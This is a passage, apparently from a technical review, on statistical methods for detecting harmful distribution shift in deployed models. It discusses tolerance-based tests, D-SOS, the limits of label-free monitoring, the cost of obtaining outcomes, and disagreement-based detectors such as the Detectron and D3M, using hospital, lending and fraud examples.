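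Subsampling is a cruder way to ignore small shifts. If the hospital tests a random 1,000 of its million cases, the critical distance goes back up to 0.061. But a shift near that size will set off an alarm on some draws and not on others, and each draw contains only about 50 patients from the growing subgroup. It is better to estimate the size of the shift from all the data and compare the estimate with a threshold.

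### Null hypotheses that allow small differences

A test can also include the threshold in its null hypothesis. Dette and colleagues test whether the distance between two distributions is at most Δ, a threshold the user chooses. With this test, more data leads to fewer alarms about trivial shifts. As the samples grow, the probability of an alarm goes to 0 if the true distance is below Δ, to the chosen significance level (such as 5%) if it equals Δ, and to 1 if it is above Δ.

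Such a test is harder to build than an ordinary one. Many drift tests shuffle cases between the two samples to find out how large a difference can arise by chance. This works if the distributions are identical, because then it doesn't matter which sample a case came from. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) explains that shuffling gives the wrong threshold once the null hypothesis allows a small difference.

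Dette and colleagues solve this by recomputing the distance on growing portions of the data, starting with the first tenth. The variation between these results measures the noise. At the 5% level, the test rejects when the squared distance exceeds Δ² by more than about 1.75 times this variation. Their version compares the distributions of an outcome for people with the same inputs, so it needs outcomes from both samples. *Strong Gaussian approximation for U-statistics in high dimensions and beyond* (2026) extends tests with a tolerance to data with many dimensions, and *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) develops one that runs continuously on a language model's behavior.

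The main difficulty is choosing Δ. Dette and colleagues compared German incomes in 2013 and 2020, and set Δ to the distance that would result if incomes had risen as fast as prices. Any distance beyond that reflects a change in real income. A hospital can't set Δ to the distance at which its model's error exceeds the tolerance, because shifts of the same size can raise the error, lower it or leave it unchanged.

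### Kamulete's test for adverse shifts

Kamulete (2022), in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*, tries to measure whether the data have become worse instead of merely different. The null hypothesis of this test, called D-SOS, is that the new sample is not substantively worse than the reference sample. It works as follows:

1. Choose a score that is higher for worse cases. It could measure how unusual an input is or how uncertain the model is about it. If outcomes are available, it could be the size of the model's error.
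2. Score every case in both samples.
3. At each possible threshold, compare the share of new cases above it with the share of reference cases above it. Kamulete calls these shares contamination rates.
4. Combine the comparisons into one number, giving more weight to high thresholds, where the worst cases are.
5. Raise an alarm only if this number is higher than chance would explain. A lower number, meaning that the data have improved, never causes an alarm.

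Let u be the share of reference cases above a threshold and C(u) the share of new cases above the same threshold. The combined number is the weighted area under the curve,

WAUC = ∫₀¹ (1 − u)² C(u) du.

If nothing has changed, C(u) = u and the WAUC is 1/12, or about 0.083. In the subgroup example, suppose the score ranks every patient in the subgroup above everyone else. When the subgroup grows from 1% to 5%, the WAUC rises to about 0.093. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the test would detect this about three times in four, while a KS test on a single feature would usually miss it.

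It also helps that D-SOS tests for change in only one direction. At the two hospitals with new scanners, the cancer model became less confident at the one where it failed and more confident at the one where it did slightly better. With uncertainty as its score, D-SOS would probably have raised an alarm only at the hospital where the model failed, while an ordinary drift test would have raised one at both.

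The result depends heavily on the score. If the score is unrelated to the growing subgroup, the WAUC stays at 0.083 and the test has nothing to detect. A score that measures how unusual an input is will cause alarms about inputs that are unusual but easy for the model, while a score based on uncertainty will miss the model's confident mistakes.

Despite the word "non-negligible", D-SOS also has no explicit tolerance for small shifts. It compares the WAUC with the values expected if both samples came from the same distribution, so on a large stream it can flag very small shifts, as other tests do. If the subgroup grew from 1% to 1.2%, the model's error would rise by only 0.08 points, but with a million cases in each sample, D-SOS would raise an alarm about 98% of the time.

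A model usually looks better on the cases it was trained on, so using the scores from those cases as the reference makes any new data look worse. R-universe's *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores*, the documentation for the test's software, describes the test as invalid under this mismatch and recommends taking the reference scores from a separate validation set.

### Large shifts and harmful shifts are different things

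We can calculate the PSI for the earlier examples by treating each group of patients as a bin. This is the most favorable case for the PSI, because a real hospital may not know which groups matter.

| Change in the patients | Model's error rates | PSI | Change in total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subgroup grows from 1% to 5%** | 45% on the subgroup, 5% on others | 0.07 | +1.6 points |
| **Group grows from 42.5% to 57.5%** | 45% on the group, 5% on others | 0.09 | +6 points |
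| **Group grows from 20% to 80%** | 13% on everyone | 1.66 | none |
| **Group grows from 20% to 80%** | 5% on the group, 45% on others | 1.66 | −24 points |

With the usual cutoff of 0.10, the hospital would miss the first two shifts, which make the model worse, and get alarms only for the two harmless ones. A cutoff of 0.06 would catch all four, but it would also raise an alarm whenever the mean of any normally distributed feature moved by about a quarter of a standard deviation, whether or not the model's error changed.

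Raising the cutoff therefore reduces the number of alarms but lets an unknown amount of harm go undetected. The bound based on total variation distance limits the harm from a covariate shift, but it requires the distance between the joint distributions of all the inputs. Thresholds on separate features give no such guarantee, because each feature can keep its distribution while the combinations change completely. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, even an input distance of zero doesn't limit the harm.

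## Can a model get worse while its inputs look the same?

Yes. A model's error rate depends on outcomes as well as inputs, and outcomes can change while the inputs stay the same. A monitor that uses only inputs and predictions cannot detect such a change, however much data it has.

### Two worlds with identical inputs

Suppose a fifth of a hospital's patients share a distinctive pattern of test results, and the model predicts a complication for every one of them. In world A, 90% of these patients develop the complication, so the model is wrong about 10% of them. In world B, only 50% do, so it is wrong about half. The inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, and the other patients have the same outcomes, so the model's overall error rate is 8 percentage points higher in world B. If we tolerate an increase of up to five points, a move from A to B is a harmful shift.

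The hospital trained and validated its model in world A. It now runs a monitor that has no access to new outcomes.

1. Whether the monitor raises an alarm depends only on the source data, the recent inputs, the model's outputs and perhaps some random numbers, such as those for shuffling cases.
2. The model is fixed, so the inputs determine its outputs. They also determine its confidence, its internal activations and the predictions of any second model trained on the source data.
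3. The alarm therefore depends only on source data, recent inputs and random numbers, which have the same distribution in both worlds.
4. So the probability of an alarm is the same in both worlds.
5. If the hospital is still in world A, nothing has changed and every alarm is false. If it is now in world B, every alarm is correct. The monitor's power therefore equals its false alarm rate.

A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate has a 5% chance of detecting the harm. Collecting more data doesn't help, because step 3 holds for samples of any size. Checking every day doesn't help either. The same reasoning applies to a label-free estimate of the model's error. The estimate for the group has the same distribution in both worlds, but the true error rates are 40 points apart. If the estimate converges to one number as the data grow, that number is wrong by at least 20 points in one of the worlds.

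In practice, the inputs rarely stay exactly the same. If they change slightly, the monitor's power can exceed its false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the data it receives before and after the change. For n independent cases, that distance is at most n times the distance for a single case. The monitor still responds only to the change in inputs, so it would raise the same alarm if the outcomes had followed the old pattern.

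### Why outcomes change on their own

A new treatment could make a medical model less accurate even though its inputs look the same. Suppose a model uses admission tests to predict which patients will die in hospital, and the hospital introduces a drug that saves many of them. Patients arrive with the same test results as before, but the model now overestimates their risk. A new recording rule could have the same effect without changing anyone's health. For example, if the hospital reclassifies its hospice ward as a separate institution, it will record fewer deaths.

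A lender might start counting a loan as in default after 60 days without payment instead of 90. It would then record more defaults among the same kinds of borrowers. A recession has a similar effect if people lose their jobs after taking out their loans.

Real lending data usually reflect several changes at once. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) examined 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. The share that ended in default rose from 13% for loans made in 2009 to 27% for those made in 2017. The borrowers' recorded features also changed a great deal, so the default rates alone don't show how much of the rise was concept shift.

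Fraud is a harder case because fraudsters adapt on purpose. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the model catches 80% of the fraud. The fraudsters then learn to make all their payments look ordinary, and the model catches almost none. Only 0.1% of payments have changed, so a KS test on any one feature will usually miss the change, even with a million payments in each sample. The overall error rate hardly changes either, so the bank would notice the harm only if it used a loss function that gives missed fraud a high weight.

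In the hospital and credit examples, the model's inputs don't include the cause of the change. If the hospital's model used drug orders, an input test could detect the new drug, but it couldn't show whether the predictions had become worse.

### What an estimate of accuracy has to assume

The two worlds are a special case of a more general result. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even with perfect knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs, you can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the unlabeled target only if assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible relation between input and outcome in the target. If two relations are possible, some classifier will have a different accuracy under each.

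Covariate shift and label shift are each strong enough assumptions to determine how inputs relate to outcomes in the target data. Under covariate shift, this relation is the same as in the source. Under label shift, the target inputs show how common each outcome has become, and the relation follows from that. But the two assumptions can give different answers for the same data, and the data don't show which one is right.

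In the simulation with overlapping clouds, class 1 makes up 25% of the source and the model's error is about 13%. The inputs could change to a mixture with 60% of points from the class 1 cloud and 40% from the other.

| Assumption | What has happened | Error on the new data | With a tolerance of five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Covariate shift** | Each point has the same chance of being class 1 as before | about 16.5% | Benign |
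| **Label shift** | Class 1 now makes up 60% of cases | about 22% | Harmful |

An operator without labels has to decide which assumption to believe, because no amount of unlabeled data can show which one is correct. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

The theorem is about classifiers in general. For one particular model, an assumption could determine the average error without determining the outcome rate for every input. For example, a hospital could assume that extra mistakes on some patients exactly offset fewer mistakes on others, but it would rarely have a good reason to.

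A method can still do well where its assumption roughly holds. Garg and colleagues propose Average Thresholded Confidence, which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the model's source error. It then estimates target error as the share of target cases below the same threshold. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Many of those benchmarks use corrupted or restyled images, and blurring a photograph of a dog doesn't change its correct label. The link between patients' data and their outcomes is less stable, and the method would give the same estimate in worlds A and B.

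Solozobov tested this limit on loan data. Four monitors tracked a logistic regression trained on loans from 2008, covering its features, predicted scores, prediction uncertainty and confidence. Solozobov then flipped the recorded outcomes of some loans, starting with 3% of those from 2009 and reaching 25% from 2013 onward. Every monitor gave exactly the same readings as before the flips, even though flipping a random quarter of outcomes would raise a 16% error rate to 33%.

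This result was guaranteed because the monitors didn't use the outcomes. Solozobov presents the test as a check that no labels had leaked into the monitors. The readings on the unaltered data are more informative. The combined alert reached "critical" in 2011 and stayed there through 2018, so a lender would have seen the same alert for those eight years whether or not anyone had flipped the outcomes.

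In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) argue that detectors which use only the features can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcome unless the features change too. This is a short version of the two-worlds argument. Solozobov also cites the paper as confirming this limit by experiment. Lukats and colleagues did test seven detectors on 11 real data streams, but they state the limit before the experiments and don't rely on the results to support it.

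### Methods that claim to detect concept drift without labels

Some claims to the contrary come from differences in vocabulary. Researchers who study data streams use "real drift" for concept shift, a change in the relation between input and outcome, and "virtual drift" for covariate shift, a change in the inputs alone. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) traces both terms to a 2014 survey by Gama and colleagues.

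*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) divides virtual drift into "zoom-in" drift, where inputs concentrate in one part of the familiar range, and "expansionary" drift, where they enter a new region. Like any covariate shift, either can be harmful.

"Concept drift" is the most confusing term. Some researchers reserve it for real drift, while others use it for any change in the data. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) uses the broad meaning and defines real drift as a change in the inputs typical of each outcome. Label shift is virtual drift under that definition, but it is usually real drift under Lukats and colleagues' definition, because a patient with given symptoms is more likely to have a disease when the disease is more common.

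A "concept drift detector" may therefore be an ordinary drift test. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) tests whether batches of recent data are further from the training data than batches of reference data are. Tan, Shih and colleagues acknowledge that without labels they can detect only virtual drift and "mixture drift", in which the inputs and the relation change together.

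With mixture drift, only the change in the inputs triggers the alarm. Solozobov added the same noise to three loan features in two versions of the data, and also flipped up to 20% of the outcomes in one version. All the monitor readings were the same for both versions.

*STUDD* (2021) trains a "student" model to reproduce the deployed model's predictions, then monitors how often the student fails to match them. This can reveal inputs unlike those the student learned from, but it can't distinguish worlds A and B, because the student would make the same mistakes in both. The detector in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (2024) uses a neural network's internal representations, which would also be the same in both worlds because the inputs determine them.

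Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that methods which monitor features or predictions assume drift in them is a sign of possible damage to performance. This is often reasonable. For example, a new disease variant may change both the symptoms and the prognosis. But the two do not necessarily change together.

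Disagreement between several models can reveal a concept shift with stable inputs only if at least one of the models has learned from new outcomes. Fixed models disagree equally often in both worlds of the two-worlds argument. For fixed models, this rules out Solozobov's suggestion that disagreement is the most promising signal of an attack that leaves the inputs unchanged.

*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes CDSeer, a method that works this way. It groups recent cases into clusters, and experts label a sample from each, at most about 1% of cases. It then spreads those labels to similar cases and trains an "inspector" model on the result. It raises an alarm when the inspector and the deployed model disagree more often than before. On data from the telecoms company Ericsson, CDSeer's precision was 57.1% higher than an earlier method's, and it used 99% fewer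 labels. It relies on similar cases having similar outcomes, so it could miss a change in a small group that shares a cluster with many unaffected cases.

Other methods replace labels with an assumption about how outcomes produce inputs. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) looks for changes in how common an outcome is, as in a disease outbreak. If sick patients have the same symptoms as before, more disease must mean more patients with those symptoms. When the inputs stay the same, the method finds no evidence of change, so it would miss the change in world B.

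An assumption about the model can exclude world B too. Zhang and colleagues note that monitors without labels can limit their false alarms only under some assumption about the model's calibration. Suppose the hospital's model gives each patient in the group a 90% risk. The model is well calibrated for these patients in world A but badly calibrated in world B, so assuming good calibration means assuming that the harmful shift hasn't happened.

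### What it costs to obtain outcomes

The hospital can easily tell the two worlds apart if it knows patients' outcomes. Suppose it learns what happened to 20 patients in the group and raises an alarm if the model was wrong about five or more. The probability of an alarm is about 4% in world A and 99% in world B.

Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, gives a striking example of what outcomes add. The simulated monitor scores each case by how probable its outcome was, given its input. When the averages of the input and the outcome both moved from 0 to 2, the relation between them changed, and the monitor found overwhelming evidence of a shift. When the averages moved to 20 and 10, the relation stayed the same, and the monitor found no evidence of a shift. The model's prediction intervals remained valid and no wider than before, so the much larger shift was benign. (Solozobov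 cites this result as a case where the relation changes and the inputs do not, which is the reverse of what it shows.)

The simplest way to get outcomes is to wait for them, but the model keeps making mistakes in the meantime. If the hospital sees 100 patients a day, the model makes eight extra mistakes a day in world B, or 112 in the two weeks before the first outcomes arrive. Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit.

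Detecting a decline takes longer when the outcome is rare. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) measured the power to detect a sudden 20-point fall in recall, the share of positive cases that a model catches. Power was 19% with about 25 positive cases after the change and 85% with about 250. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, collecting 250 cases of fraud takes about 250,000 payments.

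The outcomes that arrive may also be unrepresentative. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A doctor who acts on a correct warning may prevent the complication, and the warning then looks like a false positive in the records. One remedy for the lender is to lend to a random group of applicants, whatever the model predicts. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* warns that this causes economic and social harm. If 1,000 people receive loans they would otherwise have been refused, and 30% can't repay, the lender has 300 bad loans and 300 people have debts they can't afford.

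A small labeled audit can be much faster. Experts label a random sample of recent cases, and some methods combine these few labels with many predictions to make the estimate more precise. An audit mainly requires the experts' time. It works well for a pathology model, because a specialist can examine the same tissue right away. It works less well for predicting deaths or defaults, because experts can't label an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

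Once the hospital has labels, it should use them to estimate the model's error directly. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing whether the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes has changed. Such a test can detect a concept shift, but it can also raise an alarm for a harmless one. In *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023), Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues found that many leading detectors that use labels miss too many shifts and raise too many false alarms. They consider label-free detectors a promising addition.

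When the final outcome takes too long to observe, an operator can track an earlier event that usually precedes it, such as a first missed payment or a transfer to intensive care. Solozobov reports that the payments company Stripe uses customer disputes and signals from identity checks to detect early that a fraud model is getting worse. Such data often take little extra work to get because the organization already collects them. However, the relation between the early event and the final outcome can also change. A new drug might prevent deaths without reducing transfers to intensive care, and a hospital that tracked only transfers would not notice that its mortality model had become wrong.

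## How does training classifiers to disagree reveal harmful shift?

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients aged 18 to 52 to predict who will die within two weeks, then starts using it on patients over 85. Many classifiers would do equally well on the younger patients, and some would give opposite predictions for the older ones. The hospital can't tell from the training data which of these classifiers to prefer, so it can't be sure of its own model's predictions for the older patients. A disagreement test checks for this problem without using labels. It trains a second classifier to match the deployed model on source data and contradict it on the new inputs, and raises an alarm if doing both is unusually easy.

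If two binary classifiers disagree on 30% of the new patients, their error rates on those patients add up to at least 30%, though the hospital's own model may have made none of the errors. This reasoning assumes a covariate shift, because a disagreement test cannot detect a change in outcomes alone.

### From PQ learning to the Detectron

The idea comes from PQ learning, a theory that Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Perturbations*. P stands for the source distribution and Q for the target. A PQ learner may decline to predict on some inputs, but for any target, the share of source cases it declines plus the share of target cases it gets wrong must be small. Their algorithm, Rejectron, trains one classifier, then repeatedly searches for another that agrees with it on source data but disagrees on many target inputs. It declines to predict wherever the two differ.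 The main guarantee assumes that each input's correct answer stays the same and that some classifier in the family being searched is perfectly accurate. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that if an adversary chooses the test cases, learning is possible only when training and test labels are related in some way.

Ginsberg and colleagues point out that Rejectron is hard to use in practice because it handles only two classes, has no protection against overfitting and needs a training set that grows with the square of the original's size. For 50,000 images, that would be about 2.5 billion examples. They designed the Detectron to avoid these problems and to test whether a whole batch of new inputs comes from a harmful shift, whereas Rejectron declines individual cases.

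### How the Detectron works

The Detectron trains what Ginsberg and colleagues call constrained disagreement classifiers. Each has the same form as the deployed model f and must perform about as well on source data, but it should contradict f on as many new inputs as possible. The test has five steps:

1. Start from a copy of f and continue training it on two sets of data. On source cases, reward it for predicting the true label. On the new cases, reward it for predicting any class other than the one f chose.
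2. Stop if its accuracy on separate source cases falls by more than five points.
3. Set aside the new cases that it now contradicts, and train another classifier to contradict the rest. Continue until there are five classifiers or no cases left.
4. Calculate the share of new cases that at least one classifier contradicts.
5. Raise an alarm if this share is higher than in 95% of calibration runs, which repeat steps 1 to 4 on unseen source cases instead of new ones.

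With two classes, contradicting f just means training on the opposite label. With N classes, the reward in step 1 comes from a loss called the disagreement cross-entropy,

disagreement loss = −(1/(N − 1)) × sum over classes c other than f(x) of log g_c(x),

where g_c(x) is the probability that the new classifier g gives to class c. The loss is smallest when g gives no probability to f's answer and divides it equally among the other classes. A simpler approach would be to maximize the ordinary loss for f's answer, but that loss has no upper limit, so training would be unstable. Decision trees can't use the disagreement loss directly. For them, the Detectron copies each new case N − 1 times, gives each copy a different wrong label and gives each copy a weight of 1/(N − 1).

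The total loss adds the ordinary loss on source cases to λ times the disagreement loss on new cases, where

λ = 1/(|Q| + 1)

and |Q| is the number of new cases. This weight is meant to put agreement first. If a correct source prediction is worth 1 point, contradicting f on one of 50 new patients is worth 1/51. Contradicting it on all 50 is worth 50/51, so it would never be worth giving up even one correct source prediction.

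However, training minimizes the loss, not the number of mistakes. Suppose g starts out 99% sure of f's answer for all 50 new patients and ends up 90% sure of the opposite. The weighted loss falls by about 4.4. Lowering the probability of the correct answer from 90% to 40% on five source patients adds about 4.1, so training could reduce the total loss while introducing five new source mistakes. The check on source accuracy in step 2 is therefore important.

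Calibration is necessary because a large neural network can eventually learn to contradict f on almost any input. In an experiment with everyday photographs, the disagreement rate approached 100% on both shifted and unshifted images when training went on too long. It rose much faster on the shifted images, so the Detectron compares how easily the classifiers learn to disagree within a fixed amount of training. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when the disagreement rate on source cases is around 50%, which leaves room for a higher rate on shifted data.

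A second version of the test uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. For each case, it averages the probabilities from f and the new classifiers and calculates the entropy of that average. It then uses a KS test to compare the entropies of new and source cases, with an alarm threshold that is also set by calibration runs. The entropy version can detect when a classifier has become much less sure of f's answer but hasn't switched to another, which the disagreement rate misses.

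### The Detectron's power on small samples

Ginsberg and colleagues tested both versions on the tissue images and heart patient data described earlier, and on a new set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten types of object. They limited the false alarm rate to 5% when there was no shift. The table gives the power of each test, and its last two rows show the best result among seven other methods.

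| | Tissue images | Photographs | Heart patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Performance on source and target** | 93% and 81% accuracy | 87% and 77% accuracy | 0.88 and 0.70 AUROC |
| **Disagreement version, 10 cases** | 97% | 37% | 24% |
| **Entropy version, 10 cases** | 97% | 35% | 45% |
| **Disagreement version, 50 cases** | 96% | 83% | 82% |
| **Entropy version, 50 cases** | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| **Best other method, 10 cases** | 42% | 33% | 15% |
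| **Best other method, 50 cases** | 89% | 74% | 98% |

The result for ten tissue images is impressive, but on the photographs, the advantage with ten images is only a few points, about the size of the standard error. With 50 heart patient cases, a domain classifier performed nearly as well as the entropy version.

The table also shows that the Detectron's power is a poor measure of harm. Accuracy fell by 12 points on the tissue images and 10 on the photographs, yet with ten images the test detected the tissue shift almost every time and the photograph shift only about a third of the time. A hospital therefore can't infer from a stronger alarm that its model has lost more accuracy.

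Some evidence suggests that disagreement can help identify a model's mistakes. When Ginsberg and colleagues added more classifiers in the photograph experiment, the deployed model's accuracy rose on the photographs where no classifier contradicted it. The classifiers therefore tended to contradict the model first on the cases it got wrong. This supports using disagreement to choose cases for an expert to check, even when the disagreement doesn't settle whether the shift is harmful.

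### A test for harm that guarantees only shift

The Detectron's theorem proves less than the phrase "harmful covariate shift" suggests. It concerns a simpler test that trains a classifier to disagree on some of the target cases, then counts its disagreements on n other target cases and n unseen source cases. If the two distributions are identical, the classifier is equally likely to disagree more often on either set. Because ties are possible, the probability that it disagrees more often on the target set is at most

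½ × (1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. For ten cases, the limit is about 41%. If the true probability is higher, the distributions must differ. The theorem doesn't mention the deployed model's error, so it proves only that there is a covariate shift.

In practice, the Detectron trains and measures disagreement on the same new cases, because splitting a sample of ten would leave too few. The 5% limit on false alarms comes from calibration instead. With 100 calibration runs, the 95th percentile is uncertain, and the true false alarm rate could easily be 3% or 7%. In the heart dataset, only about 120 source patients were left for calibration, so random samples of 50 overlap heavily. They probably vary less than samples of new patients would, which would set the threshold too low.

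Ginsberg and colleagues expect few alarms when the model works well on the new inputs, because classifiers trained the same way should find it hard to disagree there. Their main experiments don't test this, since all three shifts reduced performance, and the calibration runs contain no benign shifts either. A very sensitive drift test that can't recognize harm could produce the same numbers.

In the master's thesis *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (2023), Ginsberg blacked out the corners of handwritten digits. This only lowered a classifier's accuracy from 98.5% to 98.1%, because the digits are mostly in the middle of the image. A KS test on average brightness still detected the change about 98% of the time with just ten images from each set. Ginsberg uses this example to explain why an ordinary drift test can be uninformative. The same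 shift could have been used to test Detectron, but the thesis's Detectron experiments cover only the three harmful shifts.

False alarms on benign shifts could deprive people of a useful model. Ginsberg and colleagues report that the Detectron quickly raised an alarm when a model trained on photographs of light-skinned celebrities was given photographs of people with darker skin. They warn that relying on these alarms could keep models out of some hospitals and leave their patients with worse care. Before acting on an alarm, an operator should label some of the new cases to check whether the model fails on them.

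### D3M replaces retraining with sampled predictions

The Detectron has to train new classifiers whenever an operator tests a batch, so it needs continued access to the source data. A hospital may not be allowed to keep old patient records for this purpose. In their 2025 hospital study, Nguyen and colleagues introduced a monitor called D3M, for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, that needs no training data after deployment. It works as follows:

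1. Train a neural network with a Bayesian last layer. For each input, an ordinary last layer produces one score per class, while this one produces a probability distribution over possible scores. The model's prediction is the class with the highest average probability.
2. Take a sample of unseen source cases. For each case, draw scores from the distribution, convert them into class probabilities and draw a class at random using those probabilities.
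3. Repeat the draws 5,000 times to get 5,000 sets of predictions for the same cases. Calculate how often each set disagrees with the model and keep the highest rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 1,000 samples of source cases, and store the 1,000 maximum disagreement rates.
5. After deployment, calculate the maximum disagreement rate for a batch of recent inputs in the same way. Raise an alarm if it reaches a high percentile of the stored rates, such as the 95th.

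After calibration, D3M needs only the model and the stored rates. Each check runs the inputs through the network once and draws random numbers, so a small computer in a hospital could do it. However, the model must be a neural network with a Bayesian last layer. The Detectron can also test decision trees, which are common for hospital records and other tabular data.

Nguyen and colleagues found that scores drawn from the last layer alone mostly led to the same predictions, so they also drew the classes at random, with a "temperature" setting that makes the draws more random as it rises. D3M therefore depends closely on the model's confidence. At a temperature of 1, which they used for everything except the tissue images, D3M draws each class with the model's own average probability for that class, so the chance that a drawn prediction differs from the model's is one minus the model's confidence.

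Suppose the model is 90% confident about each of 200 patients. A typical set of drawn predictions disagrees with the model on 20 patients, and the most extreme of 5,000 sets disagrees on about 37. If confidence falls to 80%, these numbers rise to 40 and about 62. Because D3M makes separate draws for each patient, the inputs affect the result only through the model's confidence, so at this setting D3M essentially tests whether the model has become less confident. The Detectron instead searches for a second classifier that performs well on source data and contradicts the first.

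### What D3M's guarantees assume

The guarantees apply to an idealized version of D3M that does carry out this search. It finds the classifier that disagrees most with the deployed model, among all those in a chosen family whose source error is no higher than the model's. The analysis covers two-class problems under covariate shift and assumes that the family contains the true relation between input and outcome.

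Nguyen and colleagues call a shift deteriorating if at least one of these classifiers disagrees with the deployed model more often on the target than on the source. Every shift that raises the model's error meets this definition, because the true relation is one of the classifiers, and the model makes a mistake whenever it disagrees with it. A shift can also meet the definition without raising the model's error, because disagreement can rise when the other classifier gets worse.

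A lemma in the paper is meant to show when rising disagreement implies rising error, but no actual shift can meet its condition, so it doesn't connect disagreement to harm. The lemma requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between source and target and ε is the model's source error. The disagreement rate is the probability of a particular set of inputs, so it can't rise by more than the total variation distance, which is at most κ.

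With enough training data, the idealized test keeps the false alarm rate close to the chosen level, but only when no classifier in the set disagrees more on the target. A shift can leave the deployed model's accuracy unchanged and still fall outside this guarantee because some other classifier in the set gets worse. If the set is very flexible, almost every shift would fall outside it. The definition of deterioration also has no tolerance, so even a tiny rise in error counts.

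The guarantee on power requires the largest disagreement rate on the target to exceed the largest on the source. This can fail for a model that isn't accurate enough. Suppose the model's source error is 10%, and the search considers two other classifiers:

| | Disagreement on source | Disagreement on target |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier A** | 5% | 15% |
| **Classifier B** | 20% | 10% |
| **Largest rate** | 20% | 15% |

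Classifier A disagrees three times as often after the shift, so the shift is deteriorating by definition. But the largest disagreement rate has fallen from 20% to 15%, so the test has little chance of detecting it, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that more data won't help. A more accurate model makes a missed detection less likely. Two classifiers that are each wrong on at most 2% of source cases can disagree on at most 4% of them, so less disagreement on the target is needed to exceed the source rate.

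Accuracy also affects how much data the test needs. The required sample grows roughly with 1/(ξ − 2ε)², where ξ is the largest rise in disagreement for any classifier in the set and ε is the source error. When ξ is 30 percentage points, raising ε from 5% to 10% cuts ξ − 2ε from 20 points to 10, so the test needs about four times as many cases.

### D3M's alarm rates

On the same three harmful shifts, D3M detected nearly all batches once they contained 200 cases, but it was erratic on smaller ones. The table shows its average power and the standard deviation over ten runs.

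| Cases in each batch | Tissue images | Photographs | Heart patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 89% ± 20 | 40% ± 10 | 38% ± 19 |
| **20** | 93% ± 5 | 45% ± 10 | 25% ± 28 |
| **50** | 99% ± 2 | 74% ± 12 | 69% ± 33 |
| **200** | 100% ± 0 | 99% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 |

Nguyen and colleagues describe these results as comparable to those of the best existing methods. However, they allowed D3M a false alarm rate of up to 10%, while the Detectron numbers in their comparison are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. They also compare D3M only with the Detectron's disagreement version. Even with the stricter 5% limit, the entropy version detected the heart shift 88% of the time with 20 patients, compared with 25% for D3M.

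D3M's reported power is higher than a hospital should expect because, for each experiment, the researchers chose settings that gave few false alarms on source data and the highest power on the harmful shift. A hospital can limit false alarms on its own source data, but it can't tune for power because it has no examples of a shift that hasn't happened yet. The researchers also repeated the training until they had ten runs with false alarm rates below 10% on unseen source data, and left out the runs that exceeded that rate. This is less of a problem, since a hospital could make the same check before deployment and recalibrate if necessary.

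The hospital records are a more useful test because they include a benign shift. The experiments used about 900 features from more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, and tested batches of 200. The first experiment used patients treated after 2018, on whom the model performed about as well as before. At a nominal level of 5%, D3M's alarm rate stayed low and was lower than those of the other methods.

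The second experiment used the harmful shift in age. The training data covered patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died within two weeks. The team mixed patients over 85 into the test data, and 7.8% of them died within two weeks. D3M detected the shift about as well as the best other methods. The alarm rates for both experiments appear only in charts, without exact numbers.

The first experiment is the stronger evidence that D3M can ignore a benign shift, because the other methods raised more alarms on the same patients. The second adds little on this point, since all the methods, including ordinary drift tests, detected the change in age. Together they cover one gradual benign shift and one extreme harmful one, but neither tests how D3M would respond to a large benign shift, such as a new scanner that changes every image without making the model less accurate.

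### When disagreement misleads

A disagreement test can miss harm when the family of classifiers is too simple. Ginsberg and colleagues give the example of two classes separated by a curved boundary. If the deployed model and the classifiers trained to contradict it can draw only straight lines, the source data may leave them almost no room to disagree, even on points far from that data, so they can all be wrong in the same places. Ginsberg and colleagues argue that such a model would often perform poorly on source data too, so nobody would deploy it. But a straight line can fit the source data well if the data cover only a short piece of the curve. If the risk of death rises slowly until 60 and steeply after that, a straight line could fit patients aged 18 to 52 very well and still be badly wrong at 85.

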